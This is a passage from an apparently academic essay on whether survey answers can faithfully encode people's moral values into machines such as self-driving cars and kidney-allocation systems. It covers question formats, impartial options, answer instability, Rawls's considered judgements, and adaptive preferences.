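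Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page where visitors could adjust nine sliders, one for each attribute, and choose equality by moving a slider to the middle. Among 585,531 users, the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained. But the site had set each slider's starting position from the visitor's earlier choices. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves, so the sliders are not an independent check.

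Even so, the sliders gave a different result for social status. In the crash scenes, visitors favoured high-status people as strongly as they favoured law-abiding pedestrians, but on the slider the most common answer was to treat high- and low-status people equally. Awad and colleagues accept that these users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on the bias in their choices. A builder who encoded the crash-scene data would therefore have given the car a value that many of the people who supplied the data did not endorse.

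### Equal treatment still needs a rule

A car cannot carry out the instruction "treat them equally" unless it also has a rule for where to steer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people who choose equality mostly want impartiality. They take the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if certain considerations do not influence it. Impartiality rules out deciding by sex, for example, but does not specify how to decide instead.

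A self-driving car could ignore who the victims are by staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between staying on course and swerving. These rules have different consequences. If a woman is ahead and a man is in the other lane, a car that stays on course will certainly kill the woman, while a random choice gives each of them an even chance of survival.

To find out which rules people accept, the researchers asked 102 participants nine questions, pairing each of three dilemmas (a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman) with each of the three rules. In every question, participants could save one person, save the other, or have the car follow the impartial rule. They chose the impartial option 76 per cent of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67 per cent when it was random choice and 61 per cent when it was alternation. The dilemma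 made a bigger difference than the rule. Participants chose impartiality 90 per cent of the time when the two people differed in sex and 74 per cent when they differed in status, but only 41 per cent when they differed in age.

The study is small, but each participant answered all nine questions, so the differences do not come from comparing different groups of people. The results also show that a vague option to ignore status can conceal people's objections to how the car does it. Some participants who would accept a car that ignores status by staying on course would rather pick a victim than have the car alternate.

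None of the three rules works well in every case. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car heading for a mother and child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or stay on course and kill both. Choosing randomly among the three options would kill both a third of the time. It seems sensible to rule out the option that kills both, then choose at random between the other two. A builder would need to think of this combination before asking anyone to approve it.

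### Declining to choose who gets a kidney

When two patients need the only available kidney, the person choosing can leave the decision to chance. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the kidney, describing each by age, drinking and number of dependants. Each participant answered 15 of these questions. Sixty had to pick a patient, while another 62 could also answer "flip a coin".

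People who could flip a coin did so 275 times out of 930, or about 30 per cent. They gave 581 votes to the more popular patient in each question and 74 to the other. Participants who had to choose gave 751 votes to the more popular patients and 149 to the others. No one could tell from these 900 votes alone how many came from people who would rather not have chosen.

People who would rather flip a coin apparently do lean towards one patient, but less strongly than people who are willing to decide. When people had to choose, the popular patients got 83 per cent of the votes. When people could flip a coin instead, the popular patients got 89 per cent if the flips are dropped as expressing no opinion, and 77 per cent if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. Statistical tests rejected both interpretations. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips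 would have to become votes for the popular patients to match the 83 per cent.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. McElfresh and colleagues report that people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when they have to pick one, but most prefer to flip a coin when that is an option. A program built on the forced choices would almost always give the kidney to the lighter drinker, while one built on the answers that allowed a coin flip would usually choose at random.

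Someone might flip a coin because the patients seem too similar, because both seem deserving, or because they don't want to be responsible. In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues fitted mathematical models of indecision to the answers of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The best-fitting model for 29 of them was one in which people flip when the patients are nearly equal in value, and for 22 others it was one in which people flip when both patients are valuable enough. The reason matters to someone building the system, because a lottery suits patients who seem equal, but a person who doesn't want the responsibility might prefer that a doctor decide.

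*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) similarly concludes that forced choices misrepresent how much authority an answer has, because a choice someone makes while conflicted or indifferent looks the same as one they firmly endorse.

Offering the coin doesn't ensure that a machine will learn when to use it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave kidney dilemmas to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, which rarely flipped the coin. The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. These models flipped the coin more often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where the human had picked a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the human had flipped. Newer models may do better, but a builder would have to check when a model flips the coin as well as how often.

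### Wording, background and order

The drop between Bigman and Gray's two studies looks like a framing effect, in which people respond differently to different descriptions of the same thing. Background information can also change moral judgements. In Huang's (2019) randomised experiment, reported in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, all participants considered the same decision by a driverless car. Some read that the law required the car to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers, some that the law required it to put its passengers first, and some that the law didn't address the matter. More people thought that sacrificing the passenger was morally required when they believed the law required the car to minimise casualties.

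This may be rational, because a law changes what passengers and pedestrians can expect from a car, and those expectations may be morally relevant. But a government that surveys the public to decide what the law should be has a problem, because some answers will depend on what people think the law already is.

The order of the questions seems to have mattered less, at least for the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues compared scenes by their position, from first to thirteenth, and found very similar effects at each. Whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right of the screen also made little difference. These checks support the worldwide averages, but they could miss the influence of one particular scene on the next. Because the site shuffled the scenes, influences in opposite directions could cancel out. A builder who asks a dozen people questions in a fixed order would not have the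 protection of shuffling. Asking the same question again later is a different test, which *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) carried out with kidney dilemmas.

### Incompatible instructions

The answers about age show how much depends on the format.

| Question | Would save the young | Chose an impartial option |
|---|---|---|
| Crash scenes with two options (Awad and colleagues) | about 75% of choices | not available |
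| General policy with two options (Bigman and Gray) | 96.1% | not available |
| "Treat the lives … equally" (Bigman and Gray) | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated rule, such as staying on course (Paulo and colleagues) | 58.8% | 41.2% |

Suppose a child is in front of the car and an elderly person is in the other lane. A builder who follows the majority in the first, second or last row will program the car to swerve and kill the elderly person. A builder who follows the third or fourth row will program it to ignore age, and if the car then stays on course, it will kill the child. Both builders can truthfully say that they asked the public and encoded what most people chose, but the car can follow only one of the two rules, and the survey answers do not determine which.

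Some of the conflict may only be apparent. A person can consistently think that a car should ignore sex but should save the woman if it has to choose by sex. The answer to the two-option question is then the person's second choice, and the builder should encode the first choice, which is to ignore sex. This explanation works well for sex, where large majorities chose impartiality whenever it was an option.

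It doesn't work as well for age, because the last three rows all include an impartial option and still produce different majorities. The samples differ, and a stated rule is more specific than a promise of equality, so wording alone may not explain the whole change. But a builder has to choose some description of the option, and each one is reasonable. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may be drawing out "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". If they are right, some stakeholders don't yet have a settled view about age that an encoding could capture faithfully.

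### By what standard is one format better?

Incompatible answers would be less worrying if one question format were better than the others, and in some respects one clearly is. A good question should offer every option the machine has. For example, a hospital can draw lots for a kidney, and a car can ignore its victims' sex or never detect it. Questions that omit these options are defective, at least when a builder treats the answers as instructions.

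The standard still leaves some problems unsolved. Asking about one attribute at a time, as Bigman and Gray did, lets people choose equality but doesn't show how they would weigh one attribute against another. For example, a car may have to hit either three people crossing illegally or one crossing legally. The Moral Machine has a real advantage here because its scenes contain such conflicts. A complete list of options also doesn't determine whether to call one of them "equal treatment" or "indiscriminate killing".

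Stakeholders could instead choose between finished cars, as in Bigman and Gray's third study, which asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die, and the other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Most respondents (89.9 per cent) chose the first. This is good evidence against a car that uses all these features, but the question again offered only two options, so someone who wanted a car to spare children but ignore wealth had to accept or reject the personal features together.

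Another standard is how well the answers predict the public's reaction. Awad and colleagues say it is important to anticipate how people will feel about the decisions programmed into cars. This is a sensible aim for a manufacturer or regulator, and researchers could test each question format by comparing its predictions with what people say after real crashes. But the format that predicted best would be the best guide to what the public will tolerate, which may differ from what is right.

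Bigman and Gray also imagine a Moral Machine that makes visitors choose between black and white victims. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people want racist cars on the road. The example is persuasive largely because readers already believe that a car should not choose its victims by race. Someone who rejects the format for that reason is using a moral judgement to assess the survey.

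Researchers make a choice of this kind whenever they use survey results to score machines. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) warns that a benchmark built on the Moral Machine uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how far language models' nine preferences are from those of the Moral Machine's visitors, and treats a smaller distance as closer alignment. On the worldwide figures, a model that ignored age, sex and status but matched the visitors on everything else would be 0.61 away from them, compared with 1.07 for a model that chose entirely at random. The first model would be more than half as far from the visitors as the random one, solely because it ignored the same three features that nine in ten of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted a car to ignore.

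## Why the same person answers differently on different days

The same person can answer a question differently on different days, even when the wording and the list of options stay the same. This is a problem for the sign-off claim because builders usually ask people once and encode what they say. If someone prefers one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday, a system that encodes Monday's answer may not reflect what that person values.

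In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues measured how often this happens. In two studies, participants chose between pairs of imaginary kidney patients, as in McElfresh and colleagues' experiments. They took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session repeated a few of the same cases among new ones. In controversial cases, people's answers differed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In the second study's uncontroversial cases, this happened about 1 per cent of the time or less.

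The low figure for easy cases makes carelessness an unlikely explanation for the rest, since people who click without reading should answer inconsistently on easy cases too. But participants varied by about 14 to 15 percentage points, roughly as much as the averages themselves, so some people hardly ever changed their answers and others did so often.

### Measuring stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind and used two measures. Response stability is the share of repeated presentations of one case in which a person gives their more frequent answer. For person i and case S,

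RS(S; i) = (times i gave their more frequent answer to S) ÷ (times i saw S).

Someone who sees a case ten times and picks the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8, or a change rate of 20 per cent. With two options, response stability can't fall below 0.5, and it rarely gets that low because even someone who tosses a coin every time will usually favour one patient by luck. Over six presentations, a coin-tosser's response stability averages about 0.66, a change rate of 34 per cent. A change rate of 20 per cent is therefore more than halfway to what chance would produce.

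Model stability concerns how people weigh the patients' features. The researchers took a person's 60 answers from one session and fitted a logistic model, which gives each feature a weight and predicts the person's choices from the weighted total. They did the same for another session and had both models predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients. Model stability is then

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) ÷ (1 − p_exp),

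where p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

The two measures can give different results. Someone who stops caring how much the patients drink may still give the same answers to the repeated cases, because those answers depend on other features. Yet models of that person from before and after the change may predict different answers for many other pairs.

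### Harder cases, less stable answers

Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people for five sessions and analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three. They described each patient by eight features: dependent children, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking, violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six cases appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise the repeated cases.

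In one of the easy cases, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only ten, but the other seven features favour the second, who has waited seven years instead of one and has no criminal record. In a harder case, both patients would gain ten years. One has waited longer and has a normal weight, while the other has two children and is less likely to reject the kidney.

Average change rates ranged from 6 to 20 per cent, and were higher for cases with more trade-offs. The researchers also estimated how hard each case was for each person. They used the person's answers to the other cases to find a weight β_F for each feature F, and calculated

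difficulty(A, B) = −|Σ β_F (A_F − B_F)|.

The sum is the gap between the two patients' total scores. A sum near zero means the person sees the patients as almost tied, and a large negative sum means an easy choice. People's answers were less stable when the case was harder for them, when they used more features and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. Its link with difficulty is weaker support for this than it looks, because noise would produce the same link. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a person whose weights never change but who makes a random error in each comparison. If the errors follow a bell curve, this person gives the answer their weights favour about 98 per cent of the time when the gap between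 two patients is twice the standard deviation of the error, but only 69 per cent of the time when the gap is half the standard deviation. The measure of difficulty also partly reflects inconsistency, since a person who answers erratically will get weights near zero, which makes every case look hard.

Whatever the cause, efficient surveys can make the problem worse. In active learning, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. One common version picks the pair of patients that its current model scores as closest to a tie, and people answer those questions least reliably. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues simulated people whose preferences changed partway through a survey. With ten features, active learning often did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes did worse. It can still save time when the preferences are fixed and only the answers are noisy.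 In that case, another version, which tracks how uncertain its model is, did better than random questions even when the noise was large.

### What changed between sessions

Keswani and colleagues divided the 404 participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
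| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a wider mix of features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

Splitting participants at the median puts about half of them on the less stable side of each measure, however stable people are in general. The group sizes therefore do not show that 153 people were unstable in absolute terms.

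Models from sessions further apart agreed less often, though the correlation was only −0.12. Each model was built from just 60 answers, so two models of a perfectly consistent person might still differ a little, but this error would not grow with the time between sessions. The decline is therefore some evidence that people were changing how they decided, and not only making random slips.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. When a small neural network was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was on average 0.16 higher for people who were less stable on both measures than for people more stable on both. When they trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the gap shrank to 0.05, but GPT-2 made more errors in all four groups. For the least stable group, networks trained on a single session also tended to get worse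 over later questions.

Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, a model that predicts that answer every time will still be wrong 20 per cent of the time. A high error rate can therefore come from variation in the person's answers, even when the model represents their values correctly.

All of these participants were lay people judging imaginary patients over a matter of days, and fewer than a third of the recruits were included in the analysis. Those who kept coming back may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out. Doctors might answer more consistently, although expertise doesn't guarantee it. When experts in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) scored proposals again after three months, only 37.5 per cent of their scores stayed the same. However, the other scores changed by only one point, and none of the scores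 were moral judgements.

### The same dilemma a week later

Psychologists had already found similar changes with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must cause one death to prevent several others. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues asked 122 adults to judge such dilemmas in two sessions. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was 0.66, which the researchers took as a sign of consistency. But a person's average can stay the same while their answers to individual dilemmas change, and a machine has to act in individual cases.

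*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) measured how often people reverse their answers to moral dilemmas. In the study, 288 people rated six dilemmas from 1 (the agent definitely should act) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated them again six to eight days later with the characters renamed. Depending on the dilemma, between 8 and 20 per cent of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, with an average of 14 per cent. The average reversal covered 3.56 points, much more than a small adjustment around the midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one answer, usually on only one or two dilemmas, so a few erratic people did not produce most of the reversals.

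The change rate in the kidney studies counts departures from a person's usual answer, so a reversal rate of 14 per cent between two occasions indicates more stability than a change rate of 14 per cent. Someone who gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If everyone were equally stable, a reversal rate of 14 per cent would mean that each person gives their usual answer about 92 per cent of the time.

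It is reasonable to change an answer after thinking of a better reason. To see whether participants were doing this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third session. Most of the changes did not last. People who had reversed their answer between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and those people accounted for under a fifth of the reversals. Self-reports can be wrong, and a person can reconsider twice, but most of the changes do not seem to have come from reasoning.

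People's general values might be steadier than their verdicts on cases. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives some support for this, as 92 per cent of 530 people agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI system about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. But the researchers showed people their old answers first, and agreeing with an old answer is easier than giving it again afresh. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected results from other studies in which people rated general moral statements twice without being shown their earlier answers. The correlations between the two ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, so some were lower than the 0.66 for dilemmas and some were higher.

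People may apply the same values differently on different days. Someone who consistently believes that both need and benefit matter can still give a kidney to the needier patient on one day and to the patient who would benefit more on another. Approval of both values therefore wouldn't settle which patient the machine should choose.

### Asking more than once

An obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and encode the most common answer. Suppose a person gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, which is in the middle of the range in Boerstler and colleagues' controversial cases, and suppose each departure from it is independent of the others. A single question recovers the usual answer 86 per cent of the time. With three questions, the majority is right if all three answers are the usual one or if exactly two are:

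0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 ≈ 0.95.

Five questions would raise this to about 98 per cent, cutting the error rate by almost two-thirds. For a decision about kidneys, that seems well worth a few extra minutes of a volunteer's time.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. But someone asked three times in one afternoon may be in the same bad mood each time, or may remember the first answer and repeat it. Choosing can also change people's preferences, most often when those preferences are weak or uncertain, according to *Constructive Alignment* (2026). Several rounds of questions could then produce a firm answer that the person did not have at the start.

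Repeating the question also fails when someone has changed their mind. Suppose a participant chooses patient A in the first three sessions, talks to a friend on dialysis, and chooses patient B in the last two. The majority answer is A, which the participant no longer believes is right. Response stability is 0.6, the same as for someone who answered A, B, A, B, A, because the formula ignores order. The order itself is only weak evidence of a change of mind. Three As and two Bs can come in ten orders, so random answers with that split would put all the As first one time in ten.

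Repeating a question cannot recover a person's usual answer if they have no settled view. If the chance of choosing A is 50 per cent, the majority of three answers will favour A half the time, and so will the majority of 99. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "non-attitudes" from survey research for responses that people give without holding an opinion. In one dataset of ratings for AI training, the same person rated an identical reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. That person may have reasonably thought the answer both balanced and evasive, and weighed those two judgements differently each time.

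Builders could keep only the answers that people give firmly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response 73.9 per cent of the time if they had originally called it much better, but only 58.6 per cent if they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences. This is reasonable for a clean test, but a hospital must still allocate a kidney when the choice between patients is close.

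### Do the errors cancel out?

Someone who surveys thousands of people may not care whether each person is consistent. If as many people switch from A to B as from B to A, the overall result stays the same. Something similar happened in *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where respondents answered one question about treatment options twice. Only 57.9 per cent of the individual choices matched, but the shares choosing the two treatments fell by 0.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

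The reply is correct when everyone is equally unstable and the sample is large. Suppose 60 per cent of people usually favour patient A, and everyone gives their usual answer 86 per cent of the time. The expected share of votes for A is 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14, or about 57 per cent. The noise narrows A's margin, but a survey of thousands would almost certainly still show A ahead.

In a small group, the noise may not cancel out. If a care home asks 25 residents and 15 of them usually favour A, the majority will choose B about 15 per cent of the time. If a robot serves only one resident, no one else's errors can cancel out that resident's own.

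A large sample doesn't help if one side answers less consistently than the other. Suppose 55 per cent of people usually favour A but give that answer only 75 per cent of the time, while the other 45 per cent favour B and say so 95 per cent of the time. The expected share for A is 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 43.5 per cent. B is likely to win even though most people usually prefer A, and surveying a million people would make that wrong result more certain.

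Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such a lopsided pattern in people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system were. Raters who were less consistent across similar requests gave scores about 13 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than more consistent raters. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

This is a warning for anyone who relies on averages, but it does not prove that inconsistency caused the lower scores. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high scores could cause consistency rather than result from it. The people removed might also have held more permissive views, in which case excluding them to clean the data would remove a minority view from the results.

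The kidney allocation studies leave open whether individual changes cancel out across a group. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often individuals changed their answers, not whether the group's overall choice stayed the same. A builder who wants to rely on cancellation would have to repeat the survey and compare the totals, especially for close cases, where a small shift could change the winner.

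### Which answer should the machine follow?

Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when a person's preferences change: the earlier one, the later one, both, neither, or an average. A rule that always takes the latest answer would reflect what the person has learned, but it would also follow an answer given when the person was tired. Averaging reduces the effect of answers given on a bad day but still gives weight to views the person has rejected.

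The right choice depends on why the answer changed. Comparing answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart can help identify the reason. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* retested people's life values within minutes, too soon for the values themselves to have changed much, so any differences would mostly be measurement error. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions, a lasting change of mind is probably not the main cause. But this comparison describes a whole set of answers and cannot show why one person's answer changed. Answers can also differ between sessions because tiredness or boredom has built up.

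Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, which would add information that choices lack. But people's accounts of their decisions may be wrong. The participants with the most stable answers relied on few features but said that more features mattered. Some of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants said they had changed their minds even though their ratings had not changed.

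Two people might begin by weighing all eight features and, by the fifth session, choose almost entirely by years of life gained. One may have concluded, after some 300 comparisons, that nothing else should count. The other may be tired and have picked the easiest number to compare. A builder should follow the first person's later answers and the second person's earlier ones, but their recorded choices could be identical.

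## The gap between stated and considered judgements

One way to tell these two participants apart is to find out which moral judgements each would hold after adequate information and reflection, free of hurry and other passing distortions. Philosophers call these considered judgements. A defender of elicitation could say that builders should have been encoding these all along, and that a single click in a survey only roughly measures them. The builder then has to say how much information and reflection is adequate, and how to infer considered judgements from the answers people give.

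### Rawls's conditions

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) looks for a reasonable method for settling conflicts between people's interests. He begins by defining a competent judge as someone who has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for prejudice, and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. The definition can't require judges to accept particular principles, because Rawls wants to use their verdicts as evidence for principles.

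Even a competent judge's verdict counts as considered only if it meets seven further conditions. Answers in a typical kidney survey fail several of them.

| Rawls's condition | Does an answer in a kidney survey meet it? |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Yes |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Usually, but not if the judge needs a kidney |
| The conflict is real, and preferably familiar and not too difficult | No, the patients are imaginary |
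| The judge has looked carefully into the facts and everyone concerned has had a say | No, the judge sees a short list of features |
| The judge feels certain | Often not, when the patients are close |
| Competent judges agree, and keep agreeing at other times | Not in controversial cases |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle | It depends on the person |

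The conditions about certainty and agreement exclude the cases where builders most want help. Rawls says that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know, none of their verdicts is a considered judgement. He could discard such cases because he was looking for principles, and clear cases may be enough to find those.

The last condition is meant to prevent circular reasoning, and it applies directly to sign-off. If stakeholders read an encoding and then judge test cases by applying it, their verdicts will match the encoding whether or not the encoding is good. A builder should therefore collect verdicts on cases before showing anyone the encoding.

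Rawls next looks for principles that reproduce the considered judgements. The principles succeed if a competent person who applied them deliberately would reach the same verdict in every case. They are unsatisfactory if they contradict, or don't cover, even one considered judgement. The smart home's encoding fails this test because it does not reproduce the considered judgement about a fire at night.

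In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls allowed both principles and judgements to be corrected, and called the goal reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of argument and theory. In the smart home case, nearly everyone would keep the judgement about the fire and change the principle. A carer who sees no harm in lying to Mr Smith about the junkyard might instead decide that the lie was wrong, if a principle against deceiving patients fits everything else the carer believes.

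Narrow reflective equilibrium removes inconsistencies from the judgements a person started with. Wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, requires the person to consider every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments for it. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it, and he described even firm convictions as "provisional fixed points". Since a builder can't wait for stakeholders to reach wide equilibrium before releasing a robot, the robot will encode judgements that they might reject after more thought.

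### Full-information accounts

Other philosophers have used idealised reflection to define what is good for a person, rather than what is morally right. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt excluded praise, threats and moral language because he wanted only facts and logic to influence the outcome. He accepted that a desire from early childhood might survive exposure to all the facts, and would then count as rational.

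In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton argues that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want the actual person to want. The informed self serves as an adviser because its own needs may differ from the actual person's. Someone who already knows a city has no use for a map, but would want their ignorant self to carry one. In *Moral Realism*, from the same year, Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

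The care-home resident who stopped taking her painkiller because it made her drowsy may be in Lonnie's position. Suppose the drowsiness would wear off within a week, and she would take the painkiller if she knew this. Both accounts then imply that taking it is good for her, although she has said plainly that she doesn't want it. A builder who followed either account would encode a prediction of what she would want if she knew more, instead of the answer she gave.

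### What people say when they have to explain

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee, discussed which features of a patient should matter, and then compared three pairs of patients, explaining each choice. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone. The researchers took these from Boerstler and colleagues' study because participants in that study had often changed their answers to them.

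Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One first said that a patient's expected working hours shouldn't matter, but then found them relevant as a sign of quality of life. Two others changed their minds about dependants when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six participants lacked confidence in their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decisions. One chose a patient with a dependant and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

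These are small numbers from a single study, and the interview may have caused some of the changes. Someone who has to give a reason may give a convenient one and then feel bound by it.

Philosophers disagree about what to do with hesitant answers. In 1971 Rawls said one could discard judgements made with little confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, a person with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality but isn't sure about it. Discarding the unsure judgements would leave this person with only the prejudices. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* drops the confidence requirement. If a builder keeps only firm answers, the encoding will reflect a person's most entrenched views, which may be the ones they have thought about least.

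### How a linear model misstates a threshold

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules instead of simply adding up the factors. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because losing a parent is enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years. The interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

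Many builders represent such choices with a linear model, which picks the patient with the higher weighted total. Take a participant for whom having any dependants is worth six extra years of life, while the number of dependants makes no difference. The participant compares these two patients:

| | Dependants | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4 | 10 |
| Patient B | 1 | 15 |

Both patients have dependants, so the participant decides by years of life and chooses B. Suppose a linear model has learned only from comparisons between patients with one dependant and patients with none. It will count each dependant as worth about six years of life. Patient A scores 4 × 6 + 10 = 34 and patient B scores 6 + 15 = 21, so the model gives the kidney to A.

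Lowering the weight doesn't help. If each dependant is worth w years, the model chooses B only when

4w + 10 < w + 15, so w < 5/3.

But the same participant would choose a patient with one dependant and ten years to gain over a patient with no dependants and 14 years to gain. To reproduce that choice, the model needs

w + 10 > 14, so w > 4.

No weight can be both below 5/3 and above 4. The participant answered consistently, so the error does not come from the kind of instability seen in the kidney studies, and asking the same questions again would not remove it.

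A builder who knows about the rule can quickly fix the model by replacing the number of dependants with a yes-or-no feature. Patient A then scores 16 and patient B 21. The difficulty is finding out which rule a stakeholder uses. Other participants counted dependants only if the children were young, which requires a different repair. A neural network could learn either rule from enough choices, but the stakeholder could not read the resulting model before approving it.

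Sign-off would not reliably catch the mistake either. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said giving features priority weights and adding them up was closest to what they did. They could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. Such a participant might sincerely approve a linear encoding as a description of their thinking, even though it gives the kidney to the wrong patient.

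### Saying and doing

People may also act differently from how they say they would. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), the psychologists Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets placed participants in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They told them that a machine would give the five mice a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button within 20 seconds to send the shock to the single mouse instead. 84 per cent of participants pressed the button, while 66 per cent of other people who only imagined the situation said they would. No mouse received a shock.

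If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 18 people in 100 would do something different from what they say. The difference wouldn't affect a builder who encodes the majority view, because most people pressed the button in both groups, but a builder whose robot serves one person could easily encode the wrong answer.

Economists often treat behaviour as the better guide to what people value, because people can claim a value without acting on it. That seems plausible for the mouse experiment, where the people who acted had more reason to take the question seriously. It is less plausible when people stand to gain from what they do. FeldmanHall and colleagues found in 2012 that people were more willing to let someone else receive electric shocks for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, and few of those people would want a machine to copy what they did.

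Rawls's writings support both sides. His 1951 conditions exclude hypothetical cases, because people have had more opportunity to reflect on problems they actually face. By 1971 he was also excluding judgements that people make when frightened or upset, and someone watching a 20-second countdown could be either. So a builder who finds a gap between words and actions can't simply treat one of them as the considered judgement.

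### Wishes that fit poor options

Someone can be well informed, calm and consistent and still want little because little has ever been available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called such wishes adaptive preferences, like that of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished these preferences, which change without the person choosing to change them, from those that people deliberately develop to suit what they can have, as a runner might take up walking after an injury.

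The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprivation can have this effect on a large scale. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. The widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen explained the result by arguing that they had come to accept their condition as normal. The survey asked about health, not wishes, but a planner who had asked people what they needed would probably have been misled in the same way.

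A care home resident might say that she doesn't mind a robot entering her room without knocking. If staff have been walking in for years, she may have stopped thinking of privacy as something she could have. More time to reflect might not help her, because she would start from the same low expectations.

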